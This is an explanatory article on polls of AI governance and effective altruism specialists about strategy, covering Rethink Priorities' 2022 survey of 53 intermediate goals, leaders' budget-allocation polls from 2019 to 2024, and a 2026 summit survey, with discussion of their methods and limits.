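# Surveys of AI governance professionals on intermediate goals and theories of change

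## Why AI governance specialists are polled about strategy

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of improving them. Since 2019, funders, research groups and event organisers have run a handful of polls on strategy among people who do this work. The questions cover what overall plan might get humanity safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, which goals along the way deserve money, and where extra effort should go. The polls are small, and most draw on a single community, whose main worry is existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently and drastically loses its prospects.

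That community often uses the term "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy coined in 2016. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large American funder that began paying for AI safety work in 2015. Its 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines transformative AI as software that affects the world's course at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software need not match human intelligence in every area. A few narrow systems would qualify if American and Russian forces used them to automate nuclear command and a large nuclear war followed.

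Strategy polls ask what to do about advanced AI, while forecasting surveys ask when it will arrive. Strategy polls grew out of the difficulty that people with money to spend on reducing the risk had in deciding what to fund.

### From final aim to single intervention

Nobody can act directly on "reduce existential risk from AI", so people need at least two levels of planning between that aim and their daily work. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in late 2022, defines the usual terms for these levels. A theory of victory is a high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI so that lasting good outcomes follow. An intermediate goal is more specific than the final aim but less specific than any one intervention. The survey gave respondents an example from global health, "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines". Convergence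 Analysis, a research group, uses a stricter definition of a theory of victory, which must describe both an endgame in which existential risk from AI stays negligible for a very long time and a believable route to it.

Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, sorts the possible routes to human-level AI into Plans A to D. Plan B is a theory of victory in which the US government backs AI development without a strong international agreement, builds a lead of a year or more, and uses that time for research into keeping AI systems under control. The US would lose its lead if a rival stole a finished model, since the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) can be copied like any other file. Someone who believes in Plan B therefore has reason to want tighter security at AI companies. This is an intermediate goal because it describes a state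 of affairs and leaves open how to reach it.

One way to reach Security Level 5, a degree of protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers, is to write a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Another way is a public programme, and the think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national sprint to the same level, covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Each is a single intervention that a funder can pay for.

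The example, read from the bottom up, is a theory of change, the causal chain by which a piece of work should produce a better outcome. Companies adopt the standard, their data centres become harder to break into, thieves fail to get the weights, the lead remains, and it gives safety researchers more time, but any of these steps can fail.

The top of the chain is also open to dispute. Marsh prefers Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. It relies on compute governance, which means using control over AI chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development. Broad pictures like this, which cover who controls development and how states relate to one another, are also called strategic visions. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*. They trace the choice among them to cruxes, which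 are questions, such as how fast AI will progress, on which a change of mind would change someone's strategy.

### Three bottlenecks at a funder

In July 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, explained why he had struggled to spend its money well. His post, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (lukeprog, 2021), appeared on the web forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He wrote that the views were his own and not the foundation's. He saw three bottlenecks, which are interconnected.

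Open Philanthropy made these grants out of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people worldwide would call themselves primarily longtermist, starting from a survey in which 40 per cent of effective altruists put the long-term future first and an estimate of about 6,500 active members of the movement. Far fewer had the skills and interest for AI governance, so most of the grants went to people who, as far as he knew, did not share the motive behind them.

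The shortage of people would have mattered less if the foundation had known which goals to fund, because it could then have hired anyone competent to pursue them. But it lacked strategic clarity, meaning that it did not know enough about which intermediate goals help and which harm to act on them. The natural remedy is research into the goals. The last bottleneck Muehlhauser described was the difficulty of defining such projects so that researchers who do not think in longtermist terms could carry them out, so the research also depended on the people who were in short supply.

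He based his view that clarity was missing on "hundreds of hours" spent discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field over the previous few years. He reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". The veterans were just as divided on more basic questions, including whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk and how a catastrophe would most likely happen. Agreement might have declined over those years, perhaps simply because there were more veterans to disagree. He thought the problem was harder than in biosecurity, which his foundation also funded for longtermist reasons.

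This evidence is limited because it is one man's account of private talks, with no list of participants and no count of who held which view. Readers cannot tell whether the veterans split evenly on most goals or whether a few dissenters blocked agreement on each. Muehlhauser also wrote that Open Philanthropy could back a goal heavily without expert agreement, but he took the disagreement in this field as a sign that the underlying questions were unresolved.

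Because of this uncertainty, Open Philanthropy favoured funding research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, along with scholarships, career advice and training for officials. It backed only a few goals outright, including work on methods for gaining high assurance that advanced AI systems will behave safely. Muehlhauser similarly advised individuals to build skills and credibility so that they would be in a position to help if a period of decisive choices arrived.

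### A commenter's objection

A day after the post appeared, a commenter called weeatquince disputed the claim that people had tried to settle these questions and found it very hard. The commenter thought that almost nobody had tried and that the work looked reasonably tractable.

weeatquince had looked in the published literature for the basic steps one would expect, such as lists of plausible goals, consensus-building exercises, scenario plans and tabletop exercises, and had found very little. People at several of the field's institutes had said, again and again, that nobody was doing this research or that it was some other organisation's job. And weeatquince had found it fairly easy to name a goal that seemed safe: that the people with influence over AI be well equipped to make good decisions when it counts. From it followed specific policies, for instance clear lines of responsibility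 when armed forces buy AI software. The commenter expected few longtermists to object.

Muehlhauser conceded that not much such work was under way at any given time. But he said people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years, and it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. He added that there was no consensus even on the goal of making government smarter about AI, although some critics thought it unimportant rather than harmful. weeatquince welcomed the news but was still surprised at the lack of progress, and asked for more of the work to be done in public.

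The request was fair. Private analysis that persuades only those who already agree may be weak, or it may be sound but address a question on which people start from very different assumptions. Outsiders cannot tell which if they see neither the arguments nor the spread of opinion. A poll at least shows the spread. Fifteen months later, Rethink Priorities surveyed people in the field about 53 possible goals, which was close to the first step that weeatquince had found missing. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, and Rethink Priorities cited Muehlhauser's posts as its reason for conducting it.

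### Why the sign matters more than the ranking

Some critics objected that smarter government was unimportant, which is an easier problem to deal with than a goal that could be harmful. A funder who picks the sixth best of ten useful goals wastes some money but still does good. The harder problem in AI governance is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm overall.

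In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave two examples of changes that could either help or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might let states with lower safety standards take the lead in AI. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum by making everyone richer, but it might also leave too little time to build safeguards.

A footnote to the same post works out the cost. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

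0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now move 20 points of probability from "nothing" to an outcome that does 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, yet it is worth half as much, and a funder with a minimum return per dollar may have to turn it down. At a 40 per cent chance of harm its expected value would be zero. The same sums put a price on strategic clarity. If research could show beforehand whether the second grant would do harm, so that the funder made it only when it would not, the expected value would climb back to 40 units.

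In older fields, such as nuclear security, it can be clearer which goals are worth pursuing. Open Philanthropy's post begins with a study of the Soviet nuclear arsenal that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded as the Soviet Union broke apart in 1991. The study led Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to write a law under which the United States had helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The foundations could not know that the study would work, but they had much less reason to doubt that securing stray warheads was good.

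In AI governance, even goals that sound plainly good, such as tighter security, are open to doubt. Delaney and colleagues judge better cybersecurity at AI developers desirable under almost all of their nine visions. Marsh agrees that data centres at Security Level 5 would greatly cut the risk of theft, but worries that they "might backfire" because leaks let outsiders see what a company is doing. A company with perfect security could automate its own AI research unnoticed, and would have more reason to race ahead, since nobody could steal the result. Both judgements can hold, because security can improve on today's without reaching Level 5, the highest level anyone has defined.

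People disagree more sharply about export controls on AI chips. In a later note in *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser lists them among arguable cases of concrete progress on worst-case risks. Marsh reports that opinions within AI Futures vary on whether they do good or harm. The controls deny China computing power, which helps Plan B, but they also encourage smuggling and a separate Chinese chip industry, which both make the agreement in Plan A harder to verify.

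One person's view of whether a policy would help or harm overall can also change. By April 2023, Muehlhauser felt able to publish a list of policies he tentatively favoured, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), noting that "much has changed" since his earlier doubts. He warned that any of the twelve could still turn out to do more harm than good. In a year, he had gone from weakly supporting subsidies for American chip factories and AI research to weakly opposing them, mainly because they might bring powerful AI sooner, and he said more analysis could lead him to support them again.

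The foundation also considers the matter unsettled. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that the field has far more evidence about AI risks and far more to fund than in 2015, but that there is still "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement", including over how different policies would affect the risks. They respond by testing several theories of change and adjusting as they learn.

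### Whom the polls count as specialists

No licence or degree defines an AI governance specialist. Rethink Priorities wrote to people it "had reason to believe are knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance", and other pollsters have also relied on their own knowledge of the field or on an event's guest list. They mostly reach researchers at institutes and universities, funders' staff, policy staff in think tanks and governments, and AI company employees who work on safety or policy. "AI governance professional" is also a job title for corporate compliance staff, whose views on strategy these polls do not collect. Half of those staff work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, according to *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025).

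Surveys about strategy may ask respondents to rate each goal, divide an imaginary budget among goals, or say where the next unit of money or effort should go. The last two questions can get different answers, because someone who would give security the largest share of a whole budget may still send the next dollar elsewhere if they think security already has enough. The formats also differ in whether they can record a belief that a goal would do harm. A rating scale can include an answer for this, but a budget share can't fall below zero, so respondents who think a goal is dangerous and those who think it is useless would both give it nothing.

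## Rating 53 goals: the Rethink Priorities survey

Michael Aird and Max Räuker ran the survey for Rethink Priorities in October and November 2022. They sent it to 229 people, and 107 answered. Citations usually give the year as 2023 because the announcement went up on 17 March of that year, but respondents answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so their answers don't reflect that release or anything later.

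Open Philanthropy commissioned the work, but Aird and Räuker also wrote for policymakers, staff at AI companies, researchers and people new to the field. They thought the report could bring more options to people's attention, help them decide how much to focus on each plan or goal, and guide further research on the same questions. They did not intend it as a list of goals to fund in ranked order.

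### The five parts

Respondents described the theory of victory they would propose, which need not be one they expected to work. The definition only required that humanity could "plausibly" manage AI that way, so a pessimist could propose a long shot because everything else looked worse.

Aird and Räuker asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals. Because the same people had also described a plan, an analyst can check whether their funding views fit that plan, for example whether those who rely on an agreement between great powers also want to fund goals that would make such an agreement easier to verify. The small sample limits these checks. If 107 people split among six plans, the average group has about 18 members, and a few unusual respondents could change its result.

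The survey counted both broad and narrow aims as intermediate goals. Respondents saw two examples from global development, better or cheaper malaria vaccines and "improve literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa". The literacy goal is broader because work on a vaccine ends in a product, whereas literacy could rise through new schools, better pay for teachers or free school meals. People who agree on the literacy goal may disagree about all of these.

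The same looseness occurs in AI surveys. If a survey asks about tighter security at AI companies, one respondent may picture better protection against ordinary criminals and another may picture Security Level 5. Marsh, who worries that Level 5 could backfire, might well support better protection against criminals but oppose Level 5. A high rating for a broad goal therefore shows that respondents favor some version of it, and a funder still has to find out which version.

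Rethink Priorities has also used the term "intermediate goals" in its work on nuclear risk. *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons* divides the possible goals into four categories and tentatively ranks one of them, lowering the odds of nuclear conflict, as the least promising place for extra effort. The researchers gave their own opinion of the nuclear goals, whereas for AI they collected other people's opinions.

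Respondents could also suggest goals missing from the list, which was sensible because a fixed list covers only what its designers thought of. The other 106 respondents didn't rate a goal that one person suggested, so readers can't compare it with the original 53. A later survey could include it, or a researcher could study it in more depth.

The remaining parts covered respondents' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and of when transformative AI would arrive. These forecasts bear on strategy. A programme that trains young officials may take fifteen years to have an effect, so a respondent who expects transformative AI within five has little reason to fund it. With forecasts and ratings from the same people, an analyst can see whether respondents disagree about a goal partly because they expect transformative AI at different times.

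Forecasts also have the advantage that many of them can eventually be checked against what happened. *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (Aird, 2023), an update on the group that produced the survey, lists a project in which Aird's colleague Patrick Levermore scored the forecasts from a 2016 survey on AI progress. Feelings about funding can't be scored this way because nobody can see what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere.

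### What a feeling about funding measures

How a respondent feels about funding a goal depends on whether they think reaching the goal would help, whether money would bring it closer, how much funding it already has, and whether the likely recipients would spend more money well. The rating is therefore not an estimate of how much risk achieving the goal would remove.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that achieving goal A would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but that a grant of $10 million would raise the chance of achieving it by only 1 per cent. The grant's expected effect is

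0.01 × 2 = 0.02 percentage points.

Achieving goal B would cut the probability by just 0.2 points, but the same grant would raise the chance of success by 20 per cent:

0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 percentage points.

A respondent who reasons like this should feel twice as good about the grant for B, even though A is ten times as important. Someone who sees only the ratings might conclude that B is more important.

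The ratings don't measure how much each goal would reduce risk. A respondent who mildly approves of a goal may expect a larger benefit from it than one who is enthusiastic, so averaging their ratings doesn't produce an estimate of the benefit. The question also sets no budget, so a respondent who likes 40 of the 53 goals can approve of all 40, while a funder has to choose among them.

The question is still useful for the survey's purpose because it is close to the decision Open Philanthropy had to make about whether to give money. It also lets respondents object, though their objections need interpreting too, because they may dislike a grant that they think is dangerous or one that they think is wasteful.

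O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, separated some of these judgements. They asked 53 experts (coincidentally also the number of goals) about 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more in funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The two average scores were multiplied to give each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

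Some areas scored very differently on importance and tractability. Access control and interface hardening, which means limiting who can reach a model and how, got 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, from four respondents. By comparison, work on finding abilities that a model has but does not show in tests got 4.38 and 4.25, from sixteen. The separate scores suggest that access control is important but that $10 million won't go far, whereas a single question about funding might have made it look like a middling idea. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger programmes over several years for most such areas.

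Their scale doesn't distinguish an area that a respondent thinks is useless from one they think is harmful, a distinction the Rethink Priorities question leaves some room for. In either case, the respondent may strongly disagree that the area would reduce severe harm, and the score is the same. This matters for the area with the highest promise score, forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. One respondent worried that the research could also advance capabilities with dangerous uses, enough to offset the gain in safety. That worry appears among the written comments but has no effect on the area's importance score, a perfect 5.00 averaged from just three ratings.

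So few people rated each area because O'Brien and colleagues encouraged experts to stick to subjects they knew, and 29 areas got too few answers to be ranked. Aird and Räuker asked a larger group about a shorter list, so each goal could draw many more ratings, but presumably some came from people who had never worked on it. Their approach is probably better for a funder comparing goals across the whole field, though ratings from three informed people may be more useful than ratings from a hundred others for judging whether a particular technical project would succeed.

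### Results under a sharing policy

The public posts announcing the survey contain no result figures. They do not show which goals respondents most wanted to fund, which theories of victory they proposed, or their expectations about risk and timing. Those findings are in a summary in an online folder, and Rethink Priorities expects its readers to follow the policy in the section "About sharing information from this report".

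At first, readers also had to request access. Rethink Priorities expected to approve every request and told anyone who had heard nothing after two days to ask again, because the delay was probably a mistake. Two days after the announcement, a reader, gabriel_wagner, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why the findings were not in the post. Another reader replied that the report gave the reasons.

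Aird replied in July 2023 that he had approved all the requests, generally within a day, and had now opened the folder to anyone with the link. He said he did this because his sense of the risks and benefits had changed and because the folder had apparently reached the limit on how many people it could be shared with individually. He did not say in the comment what the risks were. The sharing policy stayed in force. The copies of the announcement on Rethink Priorities' site and on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, still have the old instruction to request access.

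An access restriction that lets everyone through can't keep the findings from a determined reader, but it may have slowed their spread and made people notice the policy before they opened the document. Outsiders who see only the public posts can't check the numbers or argue about them. In 2021 weeatquince had asked for more of the field's strategic work to happen in public. This survey only partly met that request, with its questions and the number of respondents (107) made public.

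Other researchers have published similar material in full. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, summarises their poll of 51 experts from academia, civil society and companies that aim to build AI with human-level general abilities. The experts overwhelmingly supported many safety practices, including pre-release risk assessments and third-party audits. Good practice is a less delicate subject than whose work deserves funding. Someone can believe that every company should commission audits and still see no reason for a foundation to pay for them.

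Limited publication may also have made the Rethink Priorities survey easier to overlook. When O'Brien and colleagues describe the "few published expert surveys to date", they cite one by Schuett and colleagues and two on general attitudes to AI safety, but not the survey of 53 goals. The omission is odd because O'Brien was a research assistant on Aird's team in June 2023, but they may not have counted the survey as published.

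### How the survey aged

One of the survey's authors later commented on LessWrong that events since the survey had "majorly changed the landscape" of AI governance work, for instance by opening policy windows, periods when governments are unusually willing to act. Later readers might therefore find "odd omissions / vibes" in the report. The author still thought it was a good overview at "201 level", one step past introductory, and was pleased that two training programmes had put it on their reading lists.

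Aird wrote in a June 2023 update that excitement and concern about AI had grown among governments and the public more than people had expected for 2023. He also thought major domestic legislation that would effectively reduce large-scale risks was more achievable than people had believed. He concluded that his team should pay somewhat more attention to governments and somewhat less to companies than it had in 2022.

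These changes probably affected some ratings more than others. In October 2022, a respondent could have thought a licensing law for AI developers was an excellent idea but had little enthusiasm for funding work on it, because no legislature seemed likely to pass one. A few months later, the same person might have wanted to fund it generously without having changed their view of the law's merits. Respondents had less reason to change their minds about whether a goal would help or harm. Each rating combines views on a goal's feasibility and its merits, so readers can't correct only the outdated part. The survey also has no ratings for goals that nobody thought to list in 2022.

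Muehlhauser published a list of twelve policy ideas in April 2023 because many people had been asking him for ideas "in the wake of recent AI advances". The list includes licences for developing the most advanced models, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, and power switches that could shut down a large computing cluster in an emergency. In a footnote, Muehlhauser refers readers to the survey for more on intermediate goals, so at least one senior person at the foundation that funded it thought it worth recommending. He does not say whether any of its results influenced his choices. He presents the ideas as his own opinions and notes that many experts support each one and many oppose it.

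Most of the other visible uses are of the same kind. Over the following months, authors linked to the survey from reading lists on AI policy and on slowing AI, from the announcement of a database of policy ideas, and from a proposal for research into goals for reducing nuclear risk. A reader exploring the field called the goals and responses a valuable compilation that had shown how much there was to work on. This fits the first of Aird and Räuker's hopes, that the report would widen the range of options people consider. There is much less public evidence on whether it helped anyone choose among those options.

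By the summer of 2023, the team was moving away from the problem that had prompted the survey. In *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team*, Aird wrote that it should focus somewhat more on concrete work that decision-makers could use directly and somewhat less on strategic clarity, "at least for the coming months". Many opportunities to influence policy had opened, and strategic research was going out of date faster. He had written the update quickly, called most of the changes small or moderate, and said the team might return to strategic questions if fewer such opportunities were open. Still, a survey that takes about five months to get from its first answers to its readers is poorly suited to a field that can change this much in that time.

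The author who commented on LessWrong had said they would "perhaps" run a follow-up in a year or two, but Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published one. The closest successor is the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which came from a research group that Rethink Priorities had launched and announced in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. However, they deliberately restricted their survey to technical research and left AI governance for future surveys.

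## Dividing a budget: polls of community leaders, 2019 to 2024

The organisers of a yearly meeting of leaders in effective altruism ask what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each problem it works on, so a respondent who gives more to AI has to give less to something else. Respondents to the Rethink Priorities survey had no such limit. The answers show how people weigh AI against malaria or factory farming, but not how they would divide AI's share between governance and technical research, or among governance goals.

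Effective altruists call the broad problems they work on, such as global health and AI, causes. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), a post by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the movement's spending in 2019 at about $416 million, of which roughly $260 million came from Open Philanthropy. Global health received 44 per cent of the total and AI 10 per cent.

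The Centre for Effective Altruism has held the leaders' meeting since 2016, first as the Leaders Forum and later as the Meta Coordination Forum. Effective altruists use "meta" to mean work on building their own community. About 40 people came in September 2023, according to the Centre's *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023). They made no collective decisions, and most were community builders rather than AI governance specialists.

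### What a percentage leaves out

In the summer of 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism sent a survey to 56 people, and 33 answered. It asked them to divide resources among causes for the next five years, in rough percentages. The resources were part of Open Philanthropy's money, possible gifts from other large donors, and the work and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people. On average, respondents gave 54.3 per cent to causes concerned with the long-term future, 23.5 per cent to health and animal causes with nearer benefits, and 20.3 per cent to building the movement and researching its priorities.

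The list had two entries for AI, one for scenarios in which powerful AI comes soon and one for scenarios in which it takes longer. Commenters on the results put their combined share of the budget at about 30 per cent, with 18 per cent for the early scenarios. Because of the split, no entry averaged as much as 20 per cent, and a reader skimming the results could have missed how far ahead AI was.

The question didn't state how much each cause already received. One commenter wanted that figure and pointed out that the average for wild animal welfare, 3.5 per cent, would mean 35 of the thousand most engaged people. The leading organisation in that field employed eight, most of them part-time. AI in the early scenarios would need 180 people. The commenter wondered whether respondents had ignored the practical problem of moving from the current division to their preferred one.

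80,000 Hours later estimated roughly how resources were divided in 2019. AI had about 18 per cent of highly engaged members' work but only 10 per cent of the money. To combine the two, 80,000 Hours guessed that a year of one person's work was worth $100,000, which gave AI 13 per cent of the total. It warned that this guess could be wrong by a factor of ten. AI's share would be 10 per cent at $10,000 a year and 17 per cent at $1 million. All of these shares are well below the 28 per cent that leaders gave AI on average in 2020.

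Even with a baseline, a target of 28 per cent doesn't settle how much more AI should get. 80,000 Hours valued the movement's money and labour together at $652 million a year, with $83 million of it for AI. If the total stays fixed, AI needs

0.28 × 652 ≈ $183 million,

and the other causes lose $100 million. If the other causes keep their $569 million, AI has to grow until it makes up 28 per cent of a larger total:

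0.28 × 569 / 0.72 ≈ $221 million,

which takes $138 million in new resources. 80,000 Hours hoped that the rest would grow without necessarily taking anything from global health, but a respondent who writes "28 per cent" might equally want to move the money.

Respondents can also have different beliefs about AI's current share of the budget. If two people both answer 30 per cent, the one who thinks AI now gets 15 per cent wants to double its share, while the one who thinks it gets 45 per cent wants to cut it by a third. A funder who reads both answers as support for expansion has misunderstood the second.

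An average can also describe a view that few respondents hold. In 2019, community leaders estimated the probability that some little-noticed cause deserves more than 20 per cent of the movement's resources. The mean of 25 answers was 42.6 per cent, but a quarter were 20 per cent or lower and a quarter were 70 per cent or higher. Respondents were divided on AI too. Asked what the community might come to regret, one feared "making too big a bet on AI" and expected the bet to fail.

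### Nineteen AI safety experts in 2023

Before the 2023 forum, its organisers wrote to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. Eleven worked on governance and strategy and eleven on technical problems, including three who worked on both. Justen, Base and Li, who ran the survey for the Centre for Effective Altruism, warned that respondents had answered quickly and that the sample reflected whom the Centre's staff knew.

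This time the organisers supplied a baseline, asking what percentage of the community's talent and money should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, assuming it was receiving 30 per cent. An answer of 28 per cent would therefore have meant a slight cut in 2023, although in 2020 it implied more than doubling AI's share.

Those who answered directly gave figures from about 20 per cent to about 100 per cent. One thought 50 per cent seemed reasonable. Another, who expected powerful AI very soon, could imagine anything from somewhat less than the current share to "everything". This was partly because people can't easily move between causes and the world's other problems had not become less important. Someone else wasn't excited by how the field was using its latest resources and leaned towards 25 per cent, but wondered whether better uses might justify more than 30.

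A respondent may therefore give a low figure because they doubt that the field can spend more money well, rather than because they think the risk is small. When Justen and colleagues asked what was going badly in AI safety, the complaints included too much funding and too little time. Stating a baseline can also bias answers towards it, though the wide spread of answers suggests that this effect was weak here.

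The organisers also asked whether the field should sprint, spending its resources quickly because the next year or two offered unusual leverage, or pace itself because leverage would stay as high for five to ten years. About eight respondents favoured pacing. About five saw the next few months as a high-leverage time for policy, and four or five (Justen and colleagues give both numbers) thought the next one to two years were such a time for the whole field. Reasons to sprint included short timelines, Britain's upcoming AI safety summit and the coming American election. Respondents argued for pacing because they expected slower progress in AI and more policy windows later, and thought the field was still immature. The one to two years in question ended in 2025, so the answers now show how specialists saw their position in the first year after ChatGPT.

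In reply to open questions about what AI governance needed, respondents suggested:

- more compute governance
- regulation that requires audits
- concrete policy proposals
- a ban or pause on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks
- a ban on open-source language models, which anyone can download and modify.

Respondents also wanted more people with technical credentials, strong networks and communication skills. They did not rate each other's ideas, so any item on the list may have had only one supporter. Justen and colleagues compare the exercise to a brainstorm and expect that respondents would disagree about many of the suggestions. Some of the ideas are in tension. A pause would stop companies from building more powerful systems, for example, while auditors can supervise companies that keep building them.

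Governance and technical specialists agreed more about which talent the field lacked. The organisers asked whether respondents wanted more or less outreach to each of several groups, given how hard each group is to reach. Governance specialists ranked information security experts first and current policymakers second, followed by a tie between promising doctoral students in machine learning and graduate students in policy. Technical specialists ranked the doctoral students and security experts joint first, followed by a tie between policymakers and academics in machine learning and computer science. Only the governance specialists ranked policy students near the top. Each group has just eight members, excluding three people who do both kinds of work, and Justen and colleagues think there is a reasonable chance that the differences mean little.

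### The 2024 forum

Thirty-nine people attended the next forum, and 25 of them took a survey on strategy, according to the organisers' summary, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024). Moss and Sleegers (2025) report in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* that these respondents would give AI an average of 26.8 per cent of the movement's financial resources over the next five years. That was more than for any other cause, but individual answers ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent.

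A year earlier, forum invitees had given an average of 47 per cent to work that serves to reduce existential risk from AI. Much of the apparent drop may come from the wording, because the 2023 list had no separate entry for community building and respondents could count a student group that recruits AI researchers as AI work. In 2024 community building was a separate entry and received 10.2 per cent.

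Moss and Sleegers compared their results with the 2019 survey instead and found similar shares for AI. The share for global health had risen from 10.9 to 16.2 per cent and that for farm animal welfare from 9.5 to 15.2 per cent, while research into which causes to prioritise had fallen from 9.4 to 5.5 per cent. This comparison isn't exact either, because respondents in 2019 divided people's work as well as money.

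Leaders gave AI a similar share in both surveys, but they may have wanted a smaller increase in 2024 than in 2019. In 2019 AI had about 13 per cent of the movement's resources, so a target of around 30 per cent meant more than doubling its share. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the 2024 results, estimated that 17.8 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy granted that year went to AI. Raising that to the 26.8 per cent leaders chose in 2024 would be an increase of about half. This comparison is loose because one funder's grants are not the whole movement's budget.

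Attendees also answered a question about how quickly the community should spend its money. On average, they thought it should spend 12 per cent of its current financial resources each year for five years, or 60 per cent in all, with answers ranging from 5 to 25 per cent a year. Spending 25 per cent of current resources every year would total 125 per cent, which is possible only with new donations or investment returns, so anyone who gave that answer may have meant a quarter of whatever was left each year. Respondents singled out this question as hard to answer without more thought.

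### Should AI safety come before other ideas?

In 2023 and 2024, forum participants rated how far they agreed that AI safety ideas deserve more promotion than "other EA [effective altruism] ideas". Average agreement fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale, and in 2024 slightly more respondents disagreed than agreed. Moss and Sleegers report p=0.002, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand comparisons if the two groups came from populations with the same average opinion.

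It was the only statistically significant difference among the AI statements compared. Testing several statements raises the odds of a fluke, but this result would still be significant under a strict correction for ten tests, which lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The samples were too small to detect anything but large shifts, so opinion on the other statements may have changed too.

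The p-value can't show whether people changed their minds, because the organisers chose the 2024 attendees differently, with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions. Moss and Sleegers caution that this could account for the fall. For example, suppose half of one year's group answers 6 and the other half answers 3, for an average of 4.5. If the next year's group has one person who answers 6 for every five who answer 3, the average drops to 3.5, even if nobody has changed their mind.

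Respondents still gave AI the largest share of the money, so a lower score does not mean they had lost interest in it. They agreed most strongly with the statement that AI safety should include many more people from outside effective altruism. These views are consistent if respondents wanted AI safety to grow as a separate field while effective altruism continued to promote a wider set of ideas.

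People outside the forum were less keen on building separate fields. In 2023, Michel Justen surveyed 36 members of the wider community, recruited through a single online post. He asked whether to focus more on fields such as AI safety than on effective altruism itself. They averaged 4.1 out of 7, close to neutral, compared with 4.7 among the forum's invitees. Some respondents complained that AI already dominated the movement.

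*Community Polls for the Community* (Aldred, 2025) put the statement about promoting AI safety to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025. In the comments, readers disagreed with it for very different reasons. One thought that human-level AI was probably a long way off and that there was essentially nothing anyone could do about its safety yet. Another thought AI safety was likely to be extremely important but found "other EA ideas" too broad a category to rank below it.

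### Simpler questions

Attendees in 2024 had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two of them later wrote that they felt rushed. Another commenter suggested asking about pairs of causes in separate parts of the survey, to test whether respondents really endorse their numbers. Someone who values a dollar for AI at twice a dollar for animals, and a dollar for animals at three times a dollar for global health, should value the AI dollar at six times the health dollar. If they say twice instead, they don't have a settled view. Moss liked the idea but pointed out that people already found the survey too long.

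Moss suggested dropping the percentages for some questions and asking only whether a cause should get more or less, much as the organisers of a February 2026 summit later did. Respondents wouldn't have to work out an ideal division of the whole budget, but they would still need some idea of what the cause receives now. Moss added that the direction alone would not always be enough for the people who allocate the money.

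## Choosing what deserves more: the February 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security took a survey on whether each of several problems should get more or fewer resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the invitation-only summit. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes an earlier edition as a residential event for about 160 people, roughly three times the size of the previous year's leaders' forum.

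Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers don't say how many people came in 2026 or how many withheld consent, so the response rate can't be calculated, and they acknowledge that publishing only some of the answers adds bias. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of their report. The organisers checked all the report's claims by hand and found no errors. Such a check should catch wrong figures but is less likely to catch doubtful interpretations of correct ones.

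### Forecasts of catastrophe and of AGI

Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They also gave the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 48 of them gave a year for a 25 per cent chance. The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts as automatable once someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer has adopted them.

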